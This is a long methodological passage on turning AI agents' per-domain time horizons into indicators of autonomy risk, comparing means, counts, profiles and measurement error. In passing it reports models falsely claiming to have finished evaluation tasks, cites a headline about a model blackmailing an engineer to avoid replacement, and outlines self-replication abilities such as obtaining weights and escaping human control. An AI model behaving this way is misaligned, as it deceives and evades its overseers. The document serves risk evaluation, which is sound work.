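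M(p) = ((h₁ᵖ + … + hₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much a low score counts. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/h. Very negative values of p bring the result close to the minimum, and very large positive values bring it close to the maximum.

| Exponent p | Name | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
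|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.5 h | 4 h | 0.25 h |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.4 h | 5.3 h | 1.8 h |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 4.8 h | 5.7 h | 9.5 h |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 21 h | 6 h | 14 h |
| +∞ | Maximum | 64 h | 8 h | 16 h |

B ranks first when p is below about −0.4. Its score ranges only from 4 to 8 hours across the table, while A's varies by a factor of 128.

When p is negative, higher scores in other domains can raise the combined score only up to a limit. As long as Agent C's horizon for dealing with people stays at 15 minutes, its harmonic mean (p = −1) can't exceed 2 hours, however good it becomes at everything else. At p = −5, the limit is 23 minutes. There is no such limit when p is 0 or higher.

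Economists use the same formula to describe how easily one input to production can replace another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when replacement is impossible. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats an exponent of −0.5 (an elasticity of 2/3) as moderate dependence between tasks, and −5 (an elasticity of 1/6) as extremely strong dependence. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 1/2. These values can roughly guide a developer's choice of p, but choosing a value for a particular threat is still a judgement call.

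### The AGI score and the coherence measure

The best-known use of generalized means in AI evaluation started from an arithmetic mean of domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests of human abilities to ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

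They warn that a total can hide this kind of failure and recommend also publishing the score for each domain. They list "self-sustaining AI", which can acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate category that could arrive before AGI. A low AGI score is therefore not evidence that replication is far off.

Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to the arithmetic mean and proposed averaging the generalized mean over every exponent from −1 to 1:

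coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% (Fourati's figure for the arithmetic mean) to 24%. Fourati rejected the pure minimum as often impractical because it changes only when the weakest domain improves.

The new scores depend heavily on how the formula treats zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1% instead, GPT-5's coherence would be about 36%, even though a model that scores 1% for storing memories is barely different from one that scores zero.

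The measure can also jump when one weakness improves. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% for storing memories and was otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, but coherence, calculated with the formula, rises from 24% to about 55%. That jump is appropriate if storing memories was holding GPT-5 back. But a developer who watches only the coherence score could go from unconcerned to seriously alarmed within a single release.

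As evidence, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to the model's coherence than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

Both models are now old, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the AGI score lists no later ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the published scores. Fourati applied the coherence measure to four other models, three newer than GPT-5, using their scores on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence, at 67%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 72%.

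Another problem with taking the lowest score is that benchmarks differ in difficulty. GPT-5.1's best result was 94% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and its worst was 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of harder contest problems. Taking the minimum of the 17 percentages would make mathematics look like its weakest domain, but the 1% shows only that MathArena Apex was much harder than the other tests. Time horizons largely avoid this problem because they account for task difficulty.

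However, the coherence formula doesn't work directly on hours. It gives Agent C 8.7 hours, Agent A 7.3 and Agent B 5.7, which ranks the most balanced agent last. The formula was designed for scores that stop at 100%, but time horizons have no upper limit, so the longest ones dominate the result whenever p is well above zero. A developer can fix this by expressing each horizon as a percentage of the length the threat requires, capped at 100%. If the threat requires 8 hours in every domain, B scores 71%, C 60% and A 31%.

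A more recent application suggests that the exponent sometimes matters little. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated eight groups of mental abilities for six AI systems and used a weighted generalized mean to combine the estimates with 410 employees' reports of which abilities their work required. Over a wide range of exponents, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained first for 17 of 18 kinds of work. But all six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. The exponent changes the order of agents A, B and C because their strengths and weaknesses are very different.

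Prunty and colleagues also used a formula that can be set anywhere from the average to the minimum to estimate the abilities themselves. In simulations, an intermediate setting recovered the abilities of invented agents more reliably than pure averaging did. But they had generated the agents' results with the same formula, so the simulations can't show whether success on real tasks depends on the weakest ability or on the average, a question they left to future work.

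## Counting the domains above a cutoff

A counting rule gives the number of domains in which an agent's time horizon reaches a cutoff, the level at which a domain counts as mastered. It needs only a yes or no for each domain, rather than the time horizon that averages and the weakest-link rule need. With a cutoff of 8 hours, or one working day, Agent C scores 7, Agent B scores 4 and Agent A scores 3. To turn the count into a warning, the developer also has to decide how many mastered domains should trigger concern.

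### The two settings

| Cutoff | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 h | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 h | 3 | 0 | 7 |

B ranks first with a cutoff of 4 hours and last with a cutoff of 16 hours, because its time horizons are all 4 or 8 hours. C's count is the same at both cutoffs.

A 4-hour cutoff makes sense only if 4 hours is long enough for anything the threat requires and longer horizons add no danger. Under a 16-hour cutoff, an agent capable of 15 hours' work counts as no closer to being dangerous than one capable of 15 minutes' work. Few threats depend on the length of a working day, so 8 hours is only a convenient compromise. The cutoff should come from the threat model, and it can differ between domains. For example, if a plan needs 15 minutes of dealing with people and 8 hours of work in each other domain, the counts become 4 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C.

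The number of domains needed to trigger concern matters just as much. With an 8-hour cutoff, requiring three domains flags all three agents, requiring four flags B and C, requiring five flags only C, and requiring all eight flags none. A one-domain requirement compares the agent's longest horizon with the cutoff, and an eight-domain requirement compares its shortest, as the weakest-link rule would. Any requirement from two to seven domains is a k-out-of-n structure with a fixed task length.

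This second setting, the number of domains required, can greatly change how many cases qualify. In *Multidimensional Measurement of Richness*, Peichl and Pestel (2010) measured affluence among Germans in income, wealth, health and education. More than half were affluent in at least one of the four, but less than 1% were affluent in all four.

A count discards a lot of information. Agent A's time horizon on office documents could rise from 2 hours to 7 without changing its count at the 8-hour cutoff. But a count works even with poor data. It doesn't require knowing whether A's horizon in software engineering is 16 hours or 64, and a domain without a valid time horizon can enter the count directly as a pass or a fail.

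### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) applies a count to one of the autonomy threats. The institute used a version of fault tree analysis to divide self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there without coming back under human control. It then divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks. (Its announcement gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

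The institute tested seven models and gave each a "pass@10" score in every family, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but in only 9 on the hardest variants of the tasks. The count therefore depends on task difficulty, even when the model and the cutoff stay the same.

Ten attempts make for a generous test. If attempts were independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each would pass.

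The institute assumes that replication requires all the components, so a model that fails any of the tasks probably can't replicate. If so, counts of 15 and 19 both mean that something is missing, and which families of tasks the model fails matters more than the count. The models were good at using computing providers' websites but failed completely at a simulated identity check. They also struggled to set up lasting copies of an agent and to get past realistic defences around the weights. The institute expected the identity check to become much easier as image generators improved. A missing ability is less reassuring if models may gain it within months than if several generations of models have failed to gain it, but it lowers the count by one in either case.

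Some failures may also have come from reluctance. Models sometimes claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A count that treats these as failures could be too low for a version of the model trained to comply.

Later results show clear progress, but they are success rates, so they aren't comparable with the count of 15. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. Across those 11, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and stay there. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*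 adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

A high count can mislead because a model that can do many of the steps in a task may still struggle to complete the whole task. In tests from October 2026, Anthropic examined whether models could replicate across poorly secured internet-connected devices such as smart ovens. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

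An agent that succeeds at each of 20 independent steps 90% of the time would have a perfect count but complete the whole sequence only 12% of the time.

### Adding depth, as in poverty measurement

Economists who measure poverty have to choose the same two settings. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2008) sets one cutoff within each dimension of a person's life, such as income or schooling, and a second cutoff for how many dimensions a person must fall short in to count as poor.

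*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with four people and four dimensions. The cutoffs are an income of 500, five years of schooling, adequate nutrition and improved sanitation. One person meets all four, one falls short in one, one in two, and one in all four. Three of the people are poor if a single shortfall is enough, two if poverty requires at least two shortfalls, and one if it requires a shortfall in every dimension.

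The method gives each poor person a score equal to the share of dimensions in which they fall short, gives everyone else zero, and averages the scores to get a figure for the whole group. If people count as poor when they fall short in at least two dimensions, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.375. That equals the share of people who are poor (0.5) multiplied by the average share of dimensions in which the poor fall short (0.75).

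A further version of the method measures how far people fall below each cutoff. One of the poor people has an income of 300 against a cutoff of 500, a gap of 200/500 = 0.4. Adding up these gaps instead of counting shortfalls distinguishes people just below a cutoff from people far below it. This works only if every dimension has a meaningful numerical scale, so a developer couldn't include a pass-or-fail domain in the same way.

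For time horizons, the natural measure of depth is the number of doublings above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 8 hours, Agent A gets 3 for software engineering, 3 for AI research and 2 for cyber operations, for a total of 8. Agent C gets 1 in each of seven domains, for a total of 7. Agent B gets 0, because its best horizons are exactly 8 hours. Agent A has the greatest total depth, even though it has the lowest count at this cutoff.

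The second setting can still override this result. If concern starts at four domains, A's three aren't enough, so the method would set its depth to zero, just as it ignores the shortfalls of people who aren't poor. Suppose A's horizon in data analysis then rose from 4 hours to 8. Its depth would jump from 0 to 8, although the new domain added nothing. Alkire and colleagues note that depth measures are guaranteed to change smoothly when a single shortfall is enough to make someone poor. The equivalent here is a trigger of one domain.

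The analogy with poverty is limited because income can't fall below zero, so the gap as a share of the poverty line can't exceed 1, whereas a time horizon can rise above a cutoff without limit. Peichl and Pestel (2011) faced this problem in *Multidimensional Affluence* when they reversed the method to study the rich. They proposed two kinds of formula. In one, extra money adds less to the index the richer a person is, so the index rises if a billionaire gives money to a millionaire. In the other, extra money adds more the richer a person is, so the index rises if the millionaire gives money to the billionaire. They considered the choice between them a value judgement.

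The table applies a simple example of each to time horizons (h, in hours), with doublings in between.

| Depth above 8 h, summed over mastered domains | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off: 1 − 8/h | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Doublings: log₂(h/8) | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Accelerating: (h/8 − 1)² | 107 | 0 | 7 |

C is ahead in the first row, but in the last row A's total is 15 times C's. A threat model can specify whether horizons beyond a certain length make the harm more likely, so the choice for an autonomy indicator isn't purely a value judgement. If the threat model doesn't specify this, doublings are a sensible default.

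More fundamentally, each shortfall in a poverty measure is bad for the person who has it, so someone with more shortfalls is worse off. An agent's ability to prepare spreadsheets for 8 hours harms nobody unless it completes a set of abilities that some threat requires. Counting therefore needs a stronger justification for AI agents than for poverty. The poverty method also summarizes a population, but a developer usually has to judge one agent, so the share of people who are poor has no direct equivalent for AI agents.

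### Measurement error at the cutoff

Agent B's four best domains lie exactly on the 8-hour cutoff. If measurement errors are symmetric, each of the four will score above the cutoff half the time. On average two will be above it, and all four will be above it in only one rerun out of sixteen. If a warning requires four domains above the cutoff, a developer who tested B once would probably get no warning, and one who tested it repeatedly would get conflicting results.

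Real agents' horizons will rarely fall exactly on a cutoff, but measurement errors can also change the count when horizons are close to it. Suppose an agent has only four domains near the 8-hour cutoff, each with a true horizon of 11.3 hours, half a doubling above it. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, each domain passes 84% of the time and all four pass only half the time. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the agent would need nearly two months to get from 8 hours to 11.3, so the warning could easily come that late. By contrast, Agent A's count would be 3 in about 98% of reruns, because none of its horizons is within a doubling of the cutoff.

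Depth is less erratic, since a domain that scores slightly above the cutoff adds only a small fraction of a doubling. But it is biased upward, because errors can push a domain's contribution above zero but never below. B's depth would therefore average about 0.8 doublings instead of 0.

A developer who worries more about late warnings than false ones could count every domain whose 95% confidence interval reaches the cutoff. With the same errors of half a doubling, B's four 8-hour domains would all count in about 90% of reruns. But a domain with a true horizon of 4 hours would also count nearly half the time, so the developer would in effect have lowered the cutoff to 4 hours.

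Poverty researchers also test whether a comparison holds when the settings change, and a later chapter of *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* describes these tests. Agent C's lead over Agent A passes such a test, because C has the higher count at every cutoff above half an hour and up to 16 hours. Agent B's lead over A is much less robust, because it disappears when the cutoff is just above 8 hours.

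### Stopping short and splitting domains

A hard cutoff also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose four domains trigger a warning, and B's tests put exactly four at 8 hours. If the developer put slightly less work into the data analysis harness, that domain's horizon might fall to 7.5 hours, which would reduce the count to three and cancel the warning. The same change would lower B's geometric mean by less than 1%. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the developer did this on purpose, because neglecting a harness leaves little evidence.

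Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model's result in a test of bioweapons-related planning was just below the threshold for them. The model raised participants' success rate 2.5-fold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* (2025). But a rule meant to bind several competing companies shouldn't rely on all of them doing the same. Publishing the time horizons beside the count would at least reveal a suspicious series of near misses at 7.5 hours.

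Changing the list of domains can also change the count. Suppose a developer splits cyber operations into finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, and every agent keeps its old horizon in both. Agent A's count at the 8-hour cutoff rises from 3 to 4, enough to trigger concern, although A can't do anything new. If the developer instead merges the three technical domains into one, A's count falls to 1 and B's to 2. Reporting a share of domains doesn't solve the problem, because splitting cyber operations still raises A's share from 38% to 44%.

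Alkire and colleagues suggest grouping dimensions into categories with roughly equal weights. In the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which uses their method, the six indicators for living standards together carry the same weight as the two for health. A developer could similarly give technical work a fixed share of the total. Splitting a technical domain would then divide its weight among the new domains without increasing technical work's share.

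Despite these weaknesses, a count is probably the easiest indicator to audit and to commit to in advance. Anyone can check a rule such as "at least four of these eight domains at 8 hours" against a published list of results, and Anthropic's 2023 threshold of 50% success on a list of tasks was about as simple. Auditors only have to determine whether each domain reaches the cutoff, so they can concentrate on the domains near it. One mistaken result changes the count by at most one. For example, correcting Agent A's software engineering result from 64 hours to 16 would lower its arithmetic mean by 6 hours but leave its count at 3.

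This advantage shrinks when several domain scores are close to the cutoff, as B's are. The developer and the auditor could then reasonably disagree about whether each of those scores is above it.

### Threats that suit a count

Counting domains works best for gradual loss of control, because that threat doesn't depend on any single kind of work. Suppose the domains are weighted by wages, with office documents and dealing with people at 25% each and the other six domains sharing the rest equally. The counts at 8 hours would then be 75% for C, 33% for B and 25% for A, compared with 88%, 50% and 38% under equal weights.

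The main alternative for this threat is a wage-weighted average of success rates, which rises with partial progress. The average is better if employers hand work over to AI gradually, while the count is better if they keep a person in the job until an agent can do nearly all of it.

A count is useful mainly for ruling out the threat of replication. Suppose again that an agent needs software engineering, cyber operations, running a business, and either computer use or dealing with people. Of the 70 ways to choose four domains out of eight, only two meet these requirements. Agent B has a count of 4 at the 8-hour cutoff, but two of those domains are AI research and data analysis, which aren't required. Even a count of 7 isn't conclusive, because the missing domain could be software engineering. But a count below 4 means that the agent lacks at least one required ability at that task length.

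A count is therefore an easy first screen before more specific tests, provided the developer bases the required number of domains on the shortest plausible list of requirements. If a human accomplice handles the money and the accounts, two domains are enough, and Agent A is above the cutoff in both. Sabotage and automating AI research require a few particular abilities, so the developer should check for those directly instead of counting domains.

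## Keeping breadth and time horizon together in a profile

A developer who doesn't want to commit to a single cutoff can plot the share of domains in which an agent's time horizon is at least h, for every task length h. This breadth-by-horizon curve starts at 100% for very short tasks, never rises as tasks get longer, and drops to zero just past the agent's longest horizon.

| Task length h | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
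|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 h | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 h | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 4 h | 50% | 100% | 88% |
| 8 h | 38% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 h | 38% | 0% | 88% |
| 64 h | 25% | 0% | 0% |

B's curve stays at the top until 4 hours, then drops to half that height and ends at 8 hours. C's curve drops by one domain after 15 minutes, then stays level until it ends at 16 hours. A's curve falls in small steps from half an hour onwards, with a long tail to 64 hours.

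### Reading the other rules off the curve

A count is the height of the curve at the cutoff multiplied by the number of domains. C's curve is at 7/8 at 8 hours, so its count there is 7. The weakest-link score is the longest task length at which the curve is at 100%, which is 4 hours for B. If a threat requires any five of the eight domains, the agent's score is the longest task length at which the curve is at least 5/8.

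The averages depend on the area under the curve. Take n domains with time horizons h₁ to hₙ, and put task length on a logarithmic axis, so that each doubling has the same width. Start the axis at a length h₀ that is no longer than any of the horizons. Domain i adds 1/n to the height of the curve from h₀ to hᵢ and nothing after that. It therefore contributes a rectangle with height 1/n and width log₂(hᵢ/h₀). Adding up the rectangles gives

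area = (1/n) × [log₂(h₁/h₀) + … + log₂(hₙ/h₀)]

This is the average logarithm of the horizons, measured from h₀. Converting it back into hours gives the geometric mean, h₀ × 2^area.

Measured from 15 minutes (0.25 hours), Agent B's curve is at 100% for four doublings, up to 4 hours, and at 50% for one more, from 4 to 8 hours. The area under the curve is 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 doublings, and 0.25 × 2^4.5 is 5.7 hours, which matches B's geometric mean.

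On an ordinary axis that starts at zero, the area is the arithmetic mean instead, which for B is 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 hours. The depth measure borrowed from poverty research is the area under the curve to the right of the cutoff.

### When one curve lies above another

X dominates Y if X's curve is never below Y's and is above it somewhere. For any task length, X then reaches that length in at least as many domains as Y does. So X's longest horizon is at least as long as Y's longest, its second-longest is at least as long as Y's second-longest, and so on. A rule that treats all domains alike depends only on each agent's sorted list of horizons. If lowering a score also never raises the rule's result, the rule can't rank Y ahead of X, although it may tie them.

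For example, if Agent C's horizon for dealing with people rose from 15 minutes to 4 hours, C would dominate B, and nobody would have to argue about which formula to use. The weakest-link rule would tie them at 4 hours, and both averages would put C ahead.

None of the three agents dominates another. B's curve is the highest or joint highest up to 4 hours, C's is the highest from there to 16 hours, and only A's continues beyond 16 hours. When two curves cross, some reasonable rules must disagree about the order, because a count with a cutoff on one side of the crossing favours one agent and a count with a cutoff on the other side favours the other. Someone has to judge which task lengths matter most. This judgement is easier to debate than the exponent of a generalized mean, because people who know the threat can say whether it involves four-hour jobs or week-long ones.

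A weaker test, which economists call second-order dominance and use to compare income distributions, can settle some of the remaining cases. It compares the areas under the two curves from the left up to each task length. If one agent's area is never smaller, that agent ranks at least as high under any average in which each further doubling of a domain's horizon adds no more to the score than the doubling before. B passes this test against A. B's lead in area grows to 1.25 doublings at 8 hours, then shrinks to 0.25 doublings at 64 hours, where A's curve ends. B therefore ranks ahead of A by the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and every other generalized mean with a negative exponent.

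C does not pass the test against either of the others, because it is weak at dealing with people, which puts it behind at the start. The test also doesn't help anyone who thinks the doubling from 32 to 64 hours is the most dangerous, as it may be for AI research.

If the available tasks are too short, one agent can appear to dominate another when it does not. Suppose C's horizon for dealing with people were half an hour and the longest available tasks took 16 hours. A's three technical domains would all be recorded at 16 hours, and C would appear to dominate A. The developer should therefore end the curve at the longest task length it can measure reliably and claim dominance only up to that point.

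### Compressing the curve

A single number that combines breadth and length can hide large differences between agents. One candidate is the largest k such that the agent reaches k hours in k domains. It works like the h-index for scientists, which is the largest k such that k of a scientist's papers have at least k citations each. C scores 7, because it reaches 7 hours in seven domains but not 8 hours in eight. A and B both score 4, although their curves are very different.

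The bigger problem is that adding the number of domains to the time horizon in hours treats one more domain as equal to one more hour. Nothing about a threat justifies this, and measuring the horizon in minutes instead can change how the agents rank.

| Largest k such that k domains reach | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k minutes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| k hours | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| k working days of 8 hours | 3 | 1 | 2 |

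The h-index doesn't have this weakness, because citations and papers are both counts. A developer could fix the score by stating how many hours of time horizon each additional domain is worth, but a threat model that provided that figure would probably support a more specific rule anyway.

Two numbers do better than one. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how far an agent can get from how evenly it gets there. They plot an agent's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks and define capability as the area under the curve. An agent is fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond, whatever that difficulty is. They measure departures from this ideal by the spread,

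spread = √(2M − capability²)

where M is the area under the curve after multiplying its height at each point by the difficulty there. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

The same formulas work on a breadth-by-horizon curve, with difficulty measured in doublings above 15 minutes. A domain whose horizon is d doublings above that adds d²/(2n) to M, so 2M is the average of d² over the n domains. Subtracting the square of the average d gives the variance, so the spread is the standard deviation of the agent's horizons, in doublings.

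| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (doublings above 15 min) | 4.25 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Spread (doublings) | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Generality | 0.35 | 2 | 0.5 |

This is a fair summary of the three agents, but it is easy to misuse because generality alone doesn't measure danger. It should be reported together with time horizon. An agent limited to one minute of work in every domain would be perfectly general and harmless. If A's horizon in software engineering doubled again, its spread would rise from 2.8 to 3.0 and its generality would fall, although A would have become more capable.

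Generality helps in deciding how far to trust a capability score. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that if two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one does at least as well at every level of difficulty. This is because each agent's curve of success against difficulty is a single step, and two such steps can't cross. The less general the agents are, the less we can learn from an average score about which tasks they can do.

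Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, had asked whether the best-performing AI methods are also the most general. The later paper looked at 13 sets of results from people, other animals and machines, and found no consistent relationship. The correlation between capability and generality (rescaled to allow comparisons) ranged from −0.32, for programs that classify flowers, to 0.92, for people, monkeys and neural networks that recognize objects. Among 496 people solving mazes, it was 0.03. In a letter-series completion test, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and failed easy ones that followed other patterns, much as Agent A does. These systems are far simpler than current agents, but the results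 are a reason to measure breadth directly instead of inferring it from a high average.

### Which domains?

Even the full curve doesn't show which horizon belongs to which domain. An Agent D with A's eight horizons in reverse order could do 64-hour tasks in dealing with people and in running a business, but only half-hour tasks in software engineering and in AI research. Its curve, averages, minimum, count at every cutoff, capability and generality would all be identical to A's. Yet A would score 64 hours for automating AI research, and D would score half an hour.

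Dominance between curves has the same limitation, because one agent can dominate another through better office work and still be worse at cyber operations. A stricter comparison, which requires agent X to be at least as good as agent Y in each named domain, works for every threat. If X passes, no combination of AND, OR and k-out-of-n requirements can give it a lower score than Y, because lowering a horizon never raises the score under any of these structures.

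Publishing a table by domain next to the curve would supply the missing names. A table by threat is more useful still, because it can show which abilities each agent lacks and by how much. The table below assumes that every required ability must reach a time horizon of 16 hours, and it shows how many doublings short each agent is.

| Threat | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | None | Software 1, AI research 1 | None |
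| Replication, with a website enough to open accounts | Business 5, computer use 4 | Business 2, computer use or people 2, software 1, cyber 1 | None |
| Replication, with skill at dealing with people also required | Business 5, people 5, computer use 4 | Business 2, people 2, computer use 2, software 1, cyber 1 | People 6 |

The longest gap in each cell gives a rough idea of the time left. If time horizons in every domain doubled every 3.6 months, the recent pace for software, B would meet the strictest requirements for replication in about seven months, A in 18 and C in nearly 22. Horizons outside software may grow more slowly, as they have for driving, so these figures are closer to lower limits than forecasts. The table also shows that the trend to watch for C is progress in dealing with people, since another doubling in software would not shorten its estimate.

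### Profiles of abilities

A profile can also list underlying abilities instead of kinds of work. The most developed example is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It has 18 scales, each with a scoring guide, for how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, or how demanding it is in some other respect. The scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and understanding other minds. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

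A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, much like a 50% time horizon. To keep other difficulties from distorting the result, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural sciences was 4.3, so it should answer about half the questions at that level and more of the easier ones. Unlike a score on a general capability index, this figure doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

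To show how a profile explains failure, they describe a system whose four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is two levels short and its surplus on the third doesn't help, which is weakest-link reasoning applied to a single task.

One of ADeLe's 18 scales, volume, is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Time horizons instead express every kind of difficulty as time. Putting ten easy additions in one question raises its volume but not the mathematical ability it demands, so ADeLe can be used to distinguish it from one hard problem that takes equally long.

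To test whether the demand ratings are informative, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each statistical model used the ratings and a measure of how easy a question is to guess to predict whether the language model would answer it correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gets 0.5, as does using the language model's average score as the prediction for every question.

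| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones, and dropped further on unfamiliar benchmarks. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest match in the 2025 paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones.

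A profile is attractive for an autonomy indicator because someone could rate the demands of a step too dangerous to test, such as copying a model's weights out of a real company, and compare them with the agent's abilities. So far there is little evidence that this would work. The questions are text, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of them involve acting over many steps. Only about 300 questions measured understanding of other minds, the closest scale to dealing with people. Predictions for reasoning models, the kind most like today's agents, also lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. The predictions came from statistical models trained on each system's past results, so their accuracy supports the demand ratings more than it supports forecasting directly from the 18 ability scores.

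The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a coarser profile for policymakers, the AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities, from language and social interaction to manipulating objects, with five levels for each. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, AI gets a level only if it can handle everything up to that level robustly and reliably, which is stricter than a 50% success rate. Level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. In the trial version, AI was between levels 2 and 3.

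Those ratings date from November 2024, so they are no guide to current systems. Experts also had to use their own judgement for social interaction and creativity, which lack formal tests. And because the ratings describe the state of the art, any single agent may lack some of the abilities listed.

A composite like this suits a threat in which different models work together. Taking the best of A, B and C in each domain gives a team whose curve is at 100% up to 4 hours, 88% up to 16 hours, 38% up to 32 hours and 25% up to 64 hours. The team's curve is never below any member's, and it dominates all three. The composite assumes that the agents can hand work to each other without losses, which is optimistic.

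### Does a profile decide anything?

An obvious objection is that a profile doesn't determine whether to tighten safeguards. A developer under commercial pressure could publish a profile, point to whichever part looks reassuring and carry on. The OECD's experience partly supports this objection. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* acknowledges that the indicators can't settle value questions, such as how far AI should take over teachers' tasks. To compare occupations, the OECD (2026) measured the distance between AI's profile and the one each job requires, and turned the result into a single gap index. Office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

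But a developer can use the same method as that index to compare an agent's profile with a threat's requirements and reach a decision, as long as surpluses in some domains don't cancel out shortfalls in others.

If a developer has already judged an older model acceptable and the new model is no better in any domain, the new model won't score higher under any threat structure. The earlier judgement about capability still holds as long as the safeguards and conditions of use haven't changed. This will rarely apply to a new flagship model, but it could spare a developer a full assessment of a smaller or cheaper one.

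When the requirements are unclear, the developer can mark several points on the breadth-by-horizon chart in advance and issue a warning if an agent's curve reaches any of them. With points at 100% of domains for 4 hours, 75% for 8 hours and 25% for 32 hours, all three agents would trigger a warning. B would reach the first point through breadth, A the third through length, and C the second through a combination of the two. Choosing the points is still as much a judgement as choosing any cutoff, but unlike a single count, this rule can catch both a specialist and a generalist.

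Adding points to the chart causes more false alarms. If measurement error alone would set off each of three points 5% of the time, at least one would go off in 5% to 15% of evaluations, depending on how often the errors coincide. A developer who adds points should therefore measure more precisely or set each point a little higher, though setting them higher will delay some warnings.

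## Checking whether the indicator can be trusted

An assessor can use existing test results to work out how far measurement error could have moved the final number and whether another reasonable formula would have changed the verdict. It takes new evidence and more resources to compare the scores with performance on real work, or to find out whether the agent showed its full ability, so it makes sense to leave these checks until the indicator has passed the first two.

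### Measurement error

METR calculates the intervals around its time horizons by bootstrapping. It draws tasks at random from its own suite, so that some appear twice and others not at all, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. An assessor can do the same for a whole indicator:

1. Draw a new set of tasks at random for each domain, keeping close variants of a task together. Use the same draw for any agents or domains that share tasks.
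2. Refit the time horizons and apply the aggregation rule.
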